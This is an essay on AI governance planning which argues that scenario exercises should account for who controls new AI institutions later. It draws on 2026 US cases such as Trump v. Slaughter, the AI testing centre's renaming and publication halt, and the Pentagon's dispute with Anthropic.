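# Who will run it later? Counting the future controller when judging AI governance goals

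## How AI governance goals are tested against different futures

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through law, public institutions and companies' own rules. Much of it concerns future systems that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. People who plan for that change mostly pursue governance goals, which are nearer-term changes in law, institutions or state capacity that they expect to help the transition to advanced AI go well.

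One example is a disclosure law, which requires AI companies to publish how they deal with dangerous capabilities in their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are such laws. Winter and Bullock (2026) say in *Radical Optionality* that these laws essentially make compulsory the kind of safety document that leading companies already published voluntarily. Another example is a government testing institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute examine new models before release, sometimes jointly.

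A third goal is a licence that a company must hold before it releases a model. Four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed one in April 2024. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan in which an oversight body would grant licences in tiers, based on a model's results in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The last example is a registry of large computing facilities, so that the government knows who owns and uses the machines that can train the most capable models. The senators' plan came close to this by requiring reports from companies that buy and sell computing power in bulk. So did SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, which would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and give usage records to the state's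 attorney general.

Each of these goals gives the state something new, whether documents, expertise, a veto or a map. The state will still have it after the people who asked for it leave office.

### Why planners look for goals that survive many futures

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, argues that nobody predicts AI development well enough to choose among such goals by picking whichever suits the prediction. In a large survey that it cites, AI experts disagreed widely, and their answers shifted with the phrasing of the questions. Practised forecasters did not do much better. Predictions about yes-or-no AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus had a Brier score (a measure of squared error) of 0.207, where perfect foresight scores 0 and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and top forecasters debated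 extinction risk and had incentives to persuade one another. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI had still not converged.

Scenario planning starts from the expectation that forecasts will be poor. The planner picks some features of the future that matter and are uncertain, gives each a few possible values, and combines the values into scenarios. Convergence Analysis calls such features strategic parameters; scenario variables is a plainer name. The planner then looks for goals that are robust, meaning that they do acceptably well in all or most of the scenarios considered and not only in the likeliest one. (How to choose when a goal does well in some scenarios and badly in others is a matter for formal decision rules.)

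*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that a policy built on a single forecast tends to fail in one of two ways. Either the parties never agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or they act on one and the future turns out differently. Mengesha describes an alternative, Robust Decision Making, which tests each candidate policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails.

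### What the exercises vary

Some exercises vary only one factor. The economist Anton Korinek considered three timetables for AI that matches humans in every area: business as usual, about twenty years, and about five years. The AI company Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for the technical problem of making AI systems safe. Convergence Analysis combines the two sets into nine scenarios, few enough for a planner to consider one at a time.

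The number of possible futures grows quickly as variables are added. Hua and Belfield, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different kinds of AI development. They used five variables: which inputs matter most, how fast progress goes, what the systems can do, how many developers are at the frontier, and whether those developers are companies or states, rivals or partners. These produce 486 combinations, so they judged the law against each variable separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables with 47 values in total, which produce more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computational method to reduce the answers to four scenarios.

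Other exercises use only a few variables and compare whole strategies. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three: cooperative development, a push by one country or a small coalition to get ahead, and a global moratorium. The two main variables are how much time is left before transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align AI systems, meaning to get them to pursue the aims their makers intend. Cooperation comes out best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. The push to get ahead becomes more favorable as time shortens, and a moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short.

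The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, tested specific policies for Europe against five futures: a plateau in AI progress, a market that a few firms dominate, a US-China arms race, a turn to international diplomacy after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, and a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. CFG places these futures on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators began with more than forty policy options, scored each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the futures, and kept twenty. One of the twenty is hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, which CFG rates critical in nearly all the futures and still valuable in a plateau.

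In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine "strategic visions", or plans for how the world might get through the AI transition safely. The visions differ in how involved governments are, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers relate to one another. According to *Visions of Victory*, a BlueDot course page that sets the report as reading, the report rates each vision on the risk of AI takeover, the risk of war, the concentration of power, and feasibility. Delaney and colleagues then look for policy objectives that make sense under almost any vision. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is one such objective, but a wider American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

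### Where the later controller appears

Futures could also differ in who directs the new institution five or ten years later. The controller is whoever can in practice direct an institution's decisions at a given time, regardless of who holds that power by statute. A faithful controller uses the institution for the publicly stated purpose that justified creating it. An adverse controller might be a hostile administration, an agency that serves the firms it regulates, or an authoritarian successor.

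This is a realistic possibility. Under President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimated the total burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. Even with so light a burden, the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

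Convergence Analysis, following the researcher Matthijs Maas, defines a strategic parameter as a feature of the world that helps determine which interventions are appropriate or beneficial. The identity of the later controller fits that definition just as well as the date of advanced AI does, but it is missing from the lists. Hua and Belfield's variable for companies and states concerns who builds AI. Kilian and colleagues include a variable for the international governance bodies in place when advanced AI arrives, but it does not specify who runs them. Convergence Analysis includes authoritarian governments that use AI to surveil and control whole populations, but as a threat model, a disaster that a good strategy should prevent. It does not consider that such a government might inherit what the strategy built.

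The IAPS report comes somewhat closer, because Delaney and colleagues rate every vision against three dangers, including the concentration of power among a small group. But the dimensions in their executive summary cover how much the government does and leave out which government it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda built around four scenarios, also lists authoritarian lock-in as a route to catastrophe, along with loss of control over AI, misuse by rogue actors and war between great powers.

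*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* treats the later controller as benign partly by definition, because the plan for one country to get ahead includes the condition that those who oversee the resulting AI are held accountable. The paper does count centralisation among the plan's serious risks. But the plan still has to achieve accountability ten years on, and including it in the description makes the plan look safer than it may turn out to be.

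Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most systematic search for hidden assumptions in November 2025. Narayanan and colleagues analyzed five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk, a civil-society plan called "Zero Trust AI Governance", a paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI, SB 1047, and the senators' framework. They asked why each proposal would govern, what it would govern, who would govern and how, then inferred from how the answers fit together what must be true for the proposal to succeed. Four of the five give government the main oversight role, four depend on government having enough talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards, and four need competent outside auditors.

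In the CSET analysis, officials can fall short because they lack staff, money, or the political will to take on companies that lobby against regulation. The lack of political will overlaps with one kind of adverse controller, an administration that withholds resources from an agency it dislikes. Narayanan and colleagues do not list the assumption that officials with ample talent and will are going to use them for the stated purpose, though their remarks on licensing come close to the issue. They write that a licensing regime has to protect national security without making licences too hard for less established firms to get. An agency that served the biggest developers would want licences to be hard for newer firms to get, but the CSET analysis treats this difficulty as a problem of balance in the design.

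The proposals also rarely discuss the order in which things should happen, so Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern. For the same reason, they could not tell whether the people making the proposals thought the necessary conditions already held or would hold later. Proposals with so little detail about timing can hardly specify who will run them later.

Other proposals treat the future controller as a staffing detail. CFG notes that hiring from the companies a government regulates raises concerns about regulatory capture, and recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. Its robustness rating for the same option covers only the five AI futures. Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis plans, with an independent panel of rotating members to set its scenarios, partly to limit capture. These precautions are sensible, but neither CFG nor Mengesha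 assesses how the institution would perform if they failed.

Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, come closest to addressing the question. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the information, staff and flexible legal powers to regulate competently later, whatever the future brings. They answer the worry that regulators might misuse new powers by saying that Congress and the White House should oversee the agencies. This addresses the risk of a rogue agency but not of a rogue White House. They separately consider the harder case of a government that uses its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its enemies. They concede much of this concern, and give it as their reason for leaving wider emergency powers off their list. They also cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appears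 to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against a domestic company over its position in a contract negotiation.

Even so, Winter and Bullock use the risk of misuse as a filter. They exclude emergency powers and keep the other proposals. They keep a testing agency because they judge it quite unlikely that skill at safety testing would contribute to bad outcomes. That judgment may well be right, but their reply doesn't assign a probability to an abusive government, and a filter cannot compare a goal that is slightly open to abuse with one that is very open to abuse but also far more useful.

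### The same official in every scenario

A hypothetical case shows what this kind of test leaves out. A planner wants a licensing office that must approve any highly capable model before release, and rates the idea against CFG's five futures. In a plateau, the office has little to do and costs little. If a few firms dominate, it acts as a check on them. In an arms race, it can stop a rushed release, and in a period of diplomacy, it gives foreign inspectors someone to deal with. In a takeoff, it may be one of the few ways to slow development. The planner therefore rates the office good in every scenario and calls it robust.

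In all five ratings, the planner assumed without writing it down that the official who signs the licences is competent and wants to hold back dangerous models and let safe ones through, so the ratings cover only one kind of official. With a different official, the same futures carry other risks. In the market with a few dominant firms, an official who is close to those firms can refuse licences to their challengers. In the arms race, an administration can cite national security to withhold a licence from a company that has criticised it, and secrecy around the tests will make the refusal hard to contest. In the takeoff, whoever controls licensing decides who may release the most capable systems in existence.

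The example also suggests that assessing the controller separately, after the other variables, would not be enough. Convergence Analysis points out that variables can have combination effects. For example, someone who would generally prefer advanced AI to come later might prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy. Similarly, the licensing office does the most good under a faithful controller in the futures where AI is most powerful, but an adverse controller can also do the most harm with it in those futures. Mengesha's test of robustness, whether institutions continue to function when conditions shift, gives the wrong result here, because an office that runs smoothly for someone who wants to silence critics is worse than one that stops working.

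Adding the controller increases the planner's nine scenarios of timing and difficulty to eighteen if the controller can be either faithful or adverse, and to thirty-six if adverse controllers are split into three kinds. Even thirty-six scenarios are still manageable on paper.

None of this rules out the licensing office. An adverse controller may be unlikely, or may be able to do the same damage without the office. The four goals also may not lose equal value, since a later controller could abuse a veto much more than a published safety document. The planner needs to know how much the chance of later misuse lowers each goal's value, and whether that changes the ranking, for example whether a licensing office that looked better than a disclosure law still does.

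## Who controls an institution, and how control changes hands

The official who signs a licence may not be the person who decides which company gets it. To judge the licensing office, a planner has to find out whose wishes it follows. Control will probably pass to someone else over the years, sometimes without any change in the law.

### Legal authority and practical direction

A person controls an institution on some matter if the institution does what that person wants when its staff want something else. Different people can therefore control the same institution on different matters. For example, a testing institute's scientists may choose their own methods while someone outside the institute decides what they may publish. If two people can each block the other, they control the institution jointly.

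An institution's statute lists who may sign its decisions, but other people can direct the signer if they have power over the signer's job, budget or staff. The best-known ways to do this are appointment and dismissal. In her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss regulators, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed gentler ones. The president often chooses an agency's chair, and the White House budget office can use the budget process to influence the agency's policies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion agreeing with the majority, added that a White House office reviews major draft rules before agencies issue them and that presidents can reclassify staff. A 2025 executive order extended the review to many independent agencies. Reclassification matters because federal employees ordinarily have considerable protection against dismissal,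 but those who make or advocate policy do not. A 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more jobs into that group.

Informal reporting lines are the hardest means of control for outsiders to see. A White House aide with no legal authority over an agency can still direct it if the agency's head believes the president will side with the aide in a dispute.

These levers worked even on agencies that Congress had tried to protect. Sotomayor pointed out that the priorities of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, shifted from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden. The law then barred all four presidents from dismissing a commissioner without cause.

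### Faithful and adverse controllers

A faithful controller uses the institution for its stated purpose, but can make mistakes and argue about method. The head of a testing institute who tests too few models, or tests them badly, is a poor controller but still faithful.

A hostile administration is an elected government that rejects the institution's purpose. The easiest way for it to weaken the institution is to leave posts empty or cut funding until the institution exists mainly on paper. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, Fortune (2025) reported fears of layoffs at the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body. The institute's director had just announced her departure, and its parent agency had no permanent head.

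Redirecting an institution changes its aim but keeps its staff and money. The Biden administration set up a Chief AI Officers Council to coordinate how federal agencies govern their use of AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined official memos, executive orders and the council's membership, and found that the Trump administration aims instead to speed up adoption. That may be good policy, but someone who had campaigned for the council as a safeguard would have lost most of what they wanted.

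Starving an institution mostly stops it from doing good, but a hostile administration can also make it do harm by turning it on opponents. Gorsuch's example is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. In September 2025 the chairman objected to a television host's remarks and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", adding that the agency would have more work to do unless broadcasting companies acted.

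A captured agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. It might drop investigations, soften its findings, or write rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. If officials reliably do what the firms ask, the firms control the agency in practice, even though the officials sign its decisions. Gorsuch gives the example of William Humphrey, who joined the FTC in 1925 with close ties to lumber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. More recently, the Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) that a Biden adviser had brought in staff who then pushed for policies Anthropic supported, and that both the adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Such ties are a reason to look for capture,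 but they don't show that the company directed anything.

An authoritarian successor is a later government that uses state power to escape removal from office. It typically gives key posts to loyalists, uses investigations and licences against people who could fund or organise an opposition, and hides findings that would embarrass it. If it controlled an AI licensing office, it could refuse approval to a company whose models its opponents rely on. A hostile administration can do many of the same things, but it leaves when it loses an election, so observers may not know which kind they have until the government faces a vote it could lose.

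Each of these labels describes a controller's relation to one institution, so the same president can deprive a testing institute of resources while running the export-control office as its founders intended.

### Insulation after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Insulation means the legal or practical barriers between an institution and whoever wins political office. In the United States, the usual legal form was the independent commission, modeled on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired Commissioner William Humphrey anyway, and the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) that the firing was unlawful. Congress went on to create dozens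 of agencies with similar protections.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the listed faults. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, 6 to 3.

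Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot use all of it alone. Officers who enforce the law therefore exercise the president's power, and the president can answer to voters for their actions only if able to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, all of which Roberts counted as executive power. The Court concluded that the protection against dismissal violates the separation of powers. *Humphrey's Executor* had rested on the idea that the FTC exercised no executive power. Roberts wrote that this precedent now covers only agencies that exercise none, and that the Court overruled whatever else remained of it.

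The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) that the president can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. This also weakens other protections from political control. NPR explained in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that a president can dismiss every commissioner from the other party and leave the seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC.

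The exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose protections the Court did not rule on. Roberts wrote that it may have a special status so far as it follows the tradition of the first two national banks, which never came under full presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in her job while her lawsuit continues.

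A new AI regulator would have no such predecessor. If it grants licences, writes binding rules or sues companies, it does the kind of work that the Court called executive in the FTC's case, and the sitting president largely controls it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that each of the AI regulators recently proposed by politicians and the Treasury would ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire. He was responding to a September 2026 post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

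Gadinis says that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, but the Court left some questions open. Roberts repeated an old distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress do its own work. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its functions. An AI body that only investigated and reported to Congress might therefore still have a head the president could not fire at will, though a licensing office almost certainly could not. The ruling applies only to the federal government, so it does not put a state's AI regulator under the president.

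Gorsuch pointed out two consequences that matter to anyone designing an institution. First, the same president now directs many agencies at once. A company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a new rule from a second and a prosecution prompted by a third as well. Second, Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it will veto its return, and overriding the veto takes a supermajority. Planners therefore can't assume that Congress will take an institution back when an adverse controller arrives.

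Weaker insulation has some benefit, because a barrier to dismissal protects whoever already holds office. Roosevelt wanted to remove a commissioner with friends in the industry, but the law didn't allow it. After *Slaughter*, a new president can remove the leaders of a captured agency in the first week. Roberts made a version of this argument when he wrote that voters need to know whom to blame, and whom to fire, when officials use power badly. But the same power lets a president remove the leaders of a faithful agency just as quickly.

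Within days of the ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda and that it asserts federal consumer law could override some state AI laws. This looks like presidential control, but the ruling may not have caused it. Trump had chosen the commission's chair on his first day in office and had fired its two Democrats more than a year before the Court ruled.

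### A testing centre with three names

The US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, and its controller has changed repeatedly without Supreme Court involvement. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that it began in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

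In June 2025 the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations". By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI.

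Testing continued and grew through the first of these changes. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than forty evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued, but the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

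Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became head of the centre in April 2026 and was removed four days later. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News, in *Third AI leader out in a year*, attributed the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after three months, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

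In June, officials instructed the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while a new executive order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who does not work for the Commerce Department. The centre formally answers to the head of its parent institute and then to Lutnick, so if the Journal's sources are right, someone outside that chain decided what it could publish.

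The halt was partial at first. In July the centre still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026), a Chinese model, and worked with its British counterpart on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. In an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though Trump's action plan had asked for that work.

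By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said in an Associated Press report that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics worried that the White House might politicise the centre's findings or tone them down to please the technology industry.

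These events don't fit any one kind of controller. The long vacancies look like starvation, but an administration that wanted to kill the testing probably wouldn't have signed agreements with three more companies. Critics fear capture by the industry, but OpenAI had asked for the centre to get more money and support. On the evidence so far, the controller wants the tests done but doesn't want the public to see most of the results. Whether that counts as faithful depends on whether informing the public was part of the centre's purpose or only a habit of its early years. Security is also a plausible reason for some secrecy, since the order to stop came amid concern that new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

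Others quoted by the AP defend the closer tie to the White House, saying it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the UK institute as more influential across government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI and Anthropic credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models, but credit CAISI with none. Closeness to government also did not stop the UK institute from reporting a problem publicly. Gadinis notes that it found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and published the result.

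But the British institute also has about eight times the budget, so its success may owe little to Leung's second job. Closeness to the White House would also strengthen the centre no matter who controlled it. A president who wanted to suppress a finding could do so more easily if its staff already reported to the White House.

### Control as a path

A planner who pictures one future controller overlooks how often control can change. An institution founded in 2027 will pass through three presidential elections in its first ten years, in 2028, 2032 and 2036. Control also moves between elections. In June 2026, Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that David Sacks, a main architect of the administration's AI policy, was stepping back and that another, Sriram Krishnan, was preparing to leave. Influence was passing to a wider group of officials, whom Axios described as running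 things "for now".

The scenario variable is therefore a sequence of controllers, and the order matters. If a faithful controller comes first, an adverse one may inherit trained staff, good data and companies that are used to complying. A faithful controller may have to start again if it follows an adverse one that deprived the institution of resources.

The path can also depend on other scenario variables, especially the speed of AI progress. The Trump administration at first rejected most AI oversight. By May 2026 it was considering government review of new models before release, which Axios called a sharp change. New models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company initially held back from general release, had raised concern about cyberattacks.

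As officials took the models more seriously, other agencies took over part of the centre's work. According to a letter published by Senator Ted Budd's office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the executive order of 2 June required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber capabilities. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group tasks that CAISI was already doing. The Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning legal institute, objected that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks. It also reported that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had ordered Anthropic to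 suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

A planner should therefore not use the same probability of an adverse controller in every future. In a plateau, few senior people will care who runs a testing institute, and its scientists may be left alone. In a takeoff, the president will care a great deal. In 2026, fast progress led an administration that had opposed oversight to want some, which makes a faithful controller more likely. But fast progress also makes the institution more valuable to a government that wants to stay in power, and we can't tell from one episode which effect is larger.

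### Does "hostile" only mean the other party?

A sceptic could say that all this is partisanship in technical language, and that people call an administration hostile when their own side has lost. The objection has some merit, because each side has given the same warning about the other.

In November 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI*, an essay about what it calls "a power grab, plain and simple". It traces how Congress, in the last days of Trump's first term, passed a law telling a standards agency to write a framework for managing AI risks. The Biden administration wrote the framework and, in the think tank's view, filled it with a progressive cultural agenda. Other agencies and several state bills then treated the voluntary document as a standard. Biden's budget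 office also issued rules for the government's own use of AI. The essay warns that a president could, without asking Congress, impose these rules on federal contractors and grant recipients, which employ more than a fifth of American workers.

Eighteen months later, the other side complained. The Brennan Center objected that the cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff and that the Commerce Department was claiming broad authority over access to AI models. Khanna wanted Lutnick to justify the removal of two CAISI directors and the blocking of reports.

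Whether an administration is hostile depends on how its actions compare with the purpose stated when the institution was created, not on its party. Republicans and Democrats sometimes agree on that comparison. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, and six weeks later Khanna, a Democrat, complained about the blocked reports.

The sceptic is right that stated purposes can be vague. A document about bias or one about bioweapons could satisfy a law that requires a framework on "risk", and each side will call its version faithful. A hostile administration may also be right on the merits, since voters may have elected it because they disliked the institution. "Hostile" here means only that the institution's supporters should expect to lose the benefits they were counting on.

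A fairer way to judge a power is to ask whether its supporters would accept it without knowing who will hold office. They would write down what the institution may do, without naming anyone, and assume that its controller could be anyone with a realistic chance of winning one of the next few elections. People who trust the current president would have to imagine an opponent signing the licences, while those who distrust him would have to imagine a similar president inheriting their own side's reforms.

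People rarely design institutions this way. Roberts cites Pierce Butler, a delegate at the convention that wrote the US Constitution, who recalled that the members had George Washington in mind and based the president's powers on their opinion of "his Virtue". Congress made a similar assumption about independent agencies. Gorsuch thought it would very possibly not have given them so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them, although he conceded that it had also given wide powers to agencies that presidents always controlled.

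Trump's remark about a strong and smart president fails the test because it relies on the character of whoever holds the office as the safeguard. Another conservative argument does better. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the ruling as recognising a power that belongs to "any president", which at least commits its supporters to accepting that a Democrat would have the same power.

Publishing safety test results probably passes, since Budd and Khanna both wanted it. Imposing AI rules on every federal contractor by presidential order probably fails. The Foundation for American Innovation feared what a Democratic president would do with that power, and many of the people who wrote Biden's rules would presumably not want Trump to set the requirements. A licensing office is harder to judge because its supporters differ. Some would accept it under any plausible president because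 they think unlicensed models are more dangerous than a biased official, while others would want it only under someone they trust.

The test is biased against granting power, because anyone who always imagines the worst possible controller will refuse every power, including those the government needs to prevent a catastrophe. To use it sensibly, supporters have to consider how much harm a bad controller could do with the institution and how likely one is to take over, and weigh both against the harm of not having the institution.

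## What counts as misuse, and how much of it the institution adds

To weigh the harm a bad controller could do, a planner has to decide which harms to count. Some of what critics call abuse is incompetence or a policy they opposed, and some real abuse would have happened even without the institution. Two disputes in 2026 between the US government and the AI company Anthropic help with both problems.

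### Misuse, neglect, error and disliked policy

Misuse means deliberately using an institution's powers for an end outside its stated purpose, in a way that harms someone else. Suppose a licensing office fails to approve a safe model. If it withheld approval because the company's chief executive criticised the president, that is misuse. If a test gave a false alarm, that is an error, which can also happen under a faithful controller. If nobody read the application because the administration let the staff leave, that is neglect.

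The company is equally stuck whether the cause is error, neglect or misuse, but the planner should treat these causes differently. Errors belong in the estimate of how well the office works no matter who runs it, and neglect mostly reduces the office's benefits. Neglect can also be misuse, as when an administration empties the office of staff so that a company it dislikes never gets its licence.

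Misuse is harder to distinguish from policies that one merely dislikes. Wiblin (2026) compares two cases in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A fire chief who may close streets for public safety misuses that power by closing them arbitrarily and demanding bribes to let people through. A mayor who blocks all new housing may be doing real harm, in Wiblin's opinion, but is using zoning power for its intended purpose, which is to decide what people may build. Someone who wants more housing should count such mayors as a drawback of letting cities decide.

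Motives are hard to observe, so it helps to ask whether the official would have made the same decision without the improper motive. American courts use this test when someone accuses the government of punishing speech. The government has to show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have. An official with broad powers can find an acceptable reason for almost anything, so a weaker test would rarely detect misuse.

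### Only the harm that the institution adds

An adverse controller who takes over a new institution also has the rest of the government's powers. Marginal misuse is the harm that this controller does with the institution beyond what the same controller would have done without it:

marginal misuse = harm with the institution − harm without it

The person and their aims are the same in both terms. Only the difference between the terms belongs in the misuse discount, the share of an institution's value that a planner subtracts because an adverse controller might run it.

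Suppose a president wants to punish an AI company and could do 8 units of harm to it through contracts, export rules and investigations. A licensing office would raise that to 10. (These numbers are invented.) Because the office is convenient, the president uses it instead of the other tools. The office adds only 2 units of harm, though newspapers would blame it for all 10.

The opposite mistake is to judge an institution harmless by looking at it alone. A registry of large computing facilities gives no one the power to close them, but a president who can already search or seize property could use it to decide which buildings to start with. The registry's marginal misuse is the extra harm those existing powers do once someone has the list.

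Marginal misuse can also be negative. If a new office replaces a cruder tool, the same bad controller may do less damage than before, but only if the old tool disappears or at least becomes harder to use.

To estimate the harm without the institution, the planner has to count budgets, contracts and phone calls from officials as well as the powers with obvious names. The estimate should also include powers the controller could quickly create, because a determined president will not settle for the laws in force in 2026. An executive order takes days, and a new interpretation of an old statute takes as long as lawyers need to write it. If a future president could set up an equivalent licensing office within six months of taking power, founding one now adds only six months of harm, plus any further harm that an experienced office could do and a new one could not. That further harm may be large,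 because training a team of model testers takes longer than signing an order.

Without the institution, developers would still have power over AI, because they would decide for themselves what to build and release.

### The Pentagon's supply chain label

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, recounted the contract's history on EconTalk (2026). The Biden administration agreed to several restrictions on classified use, including bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept much the same restrictions. That autumn it asked instead for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

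The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

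Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Hegseth did not carry out the other threat, to use the Defense Production Act.

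The government's reasons come mostly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He objected that the company's terms went beyond the law and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions press reports that the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

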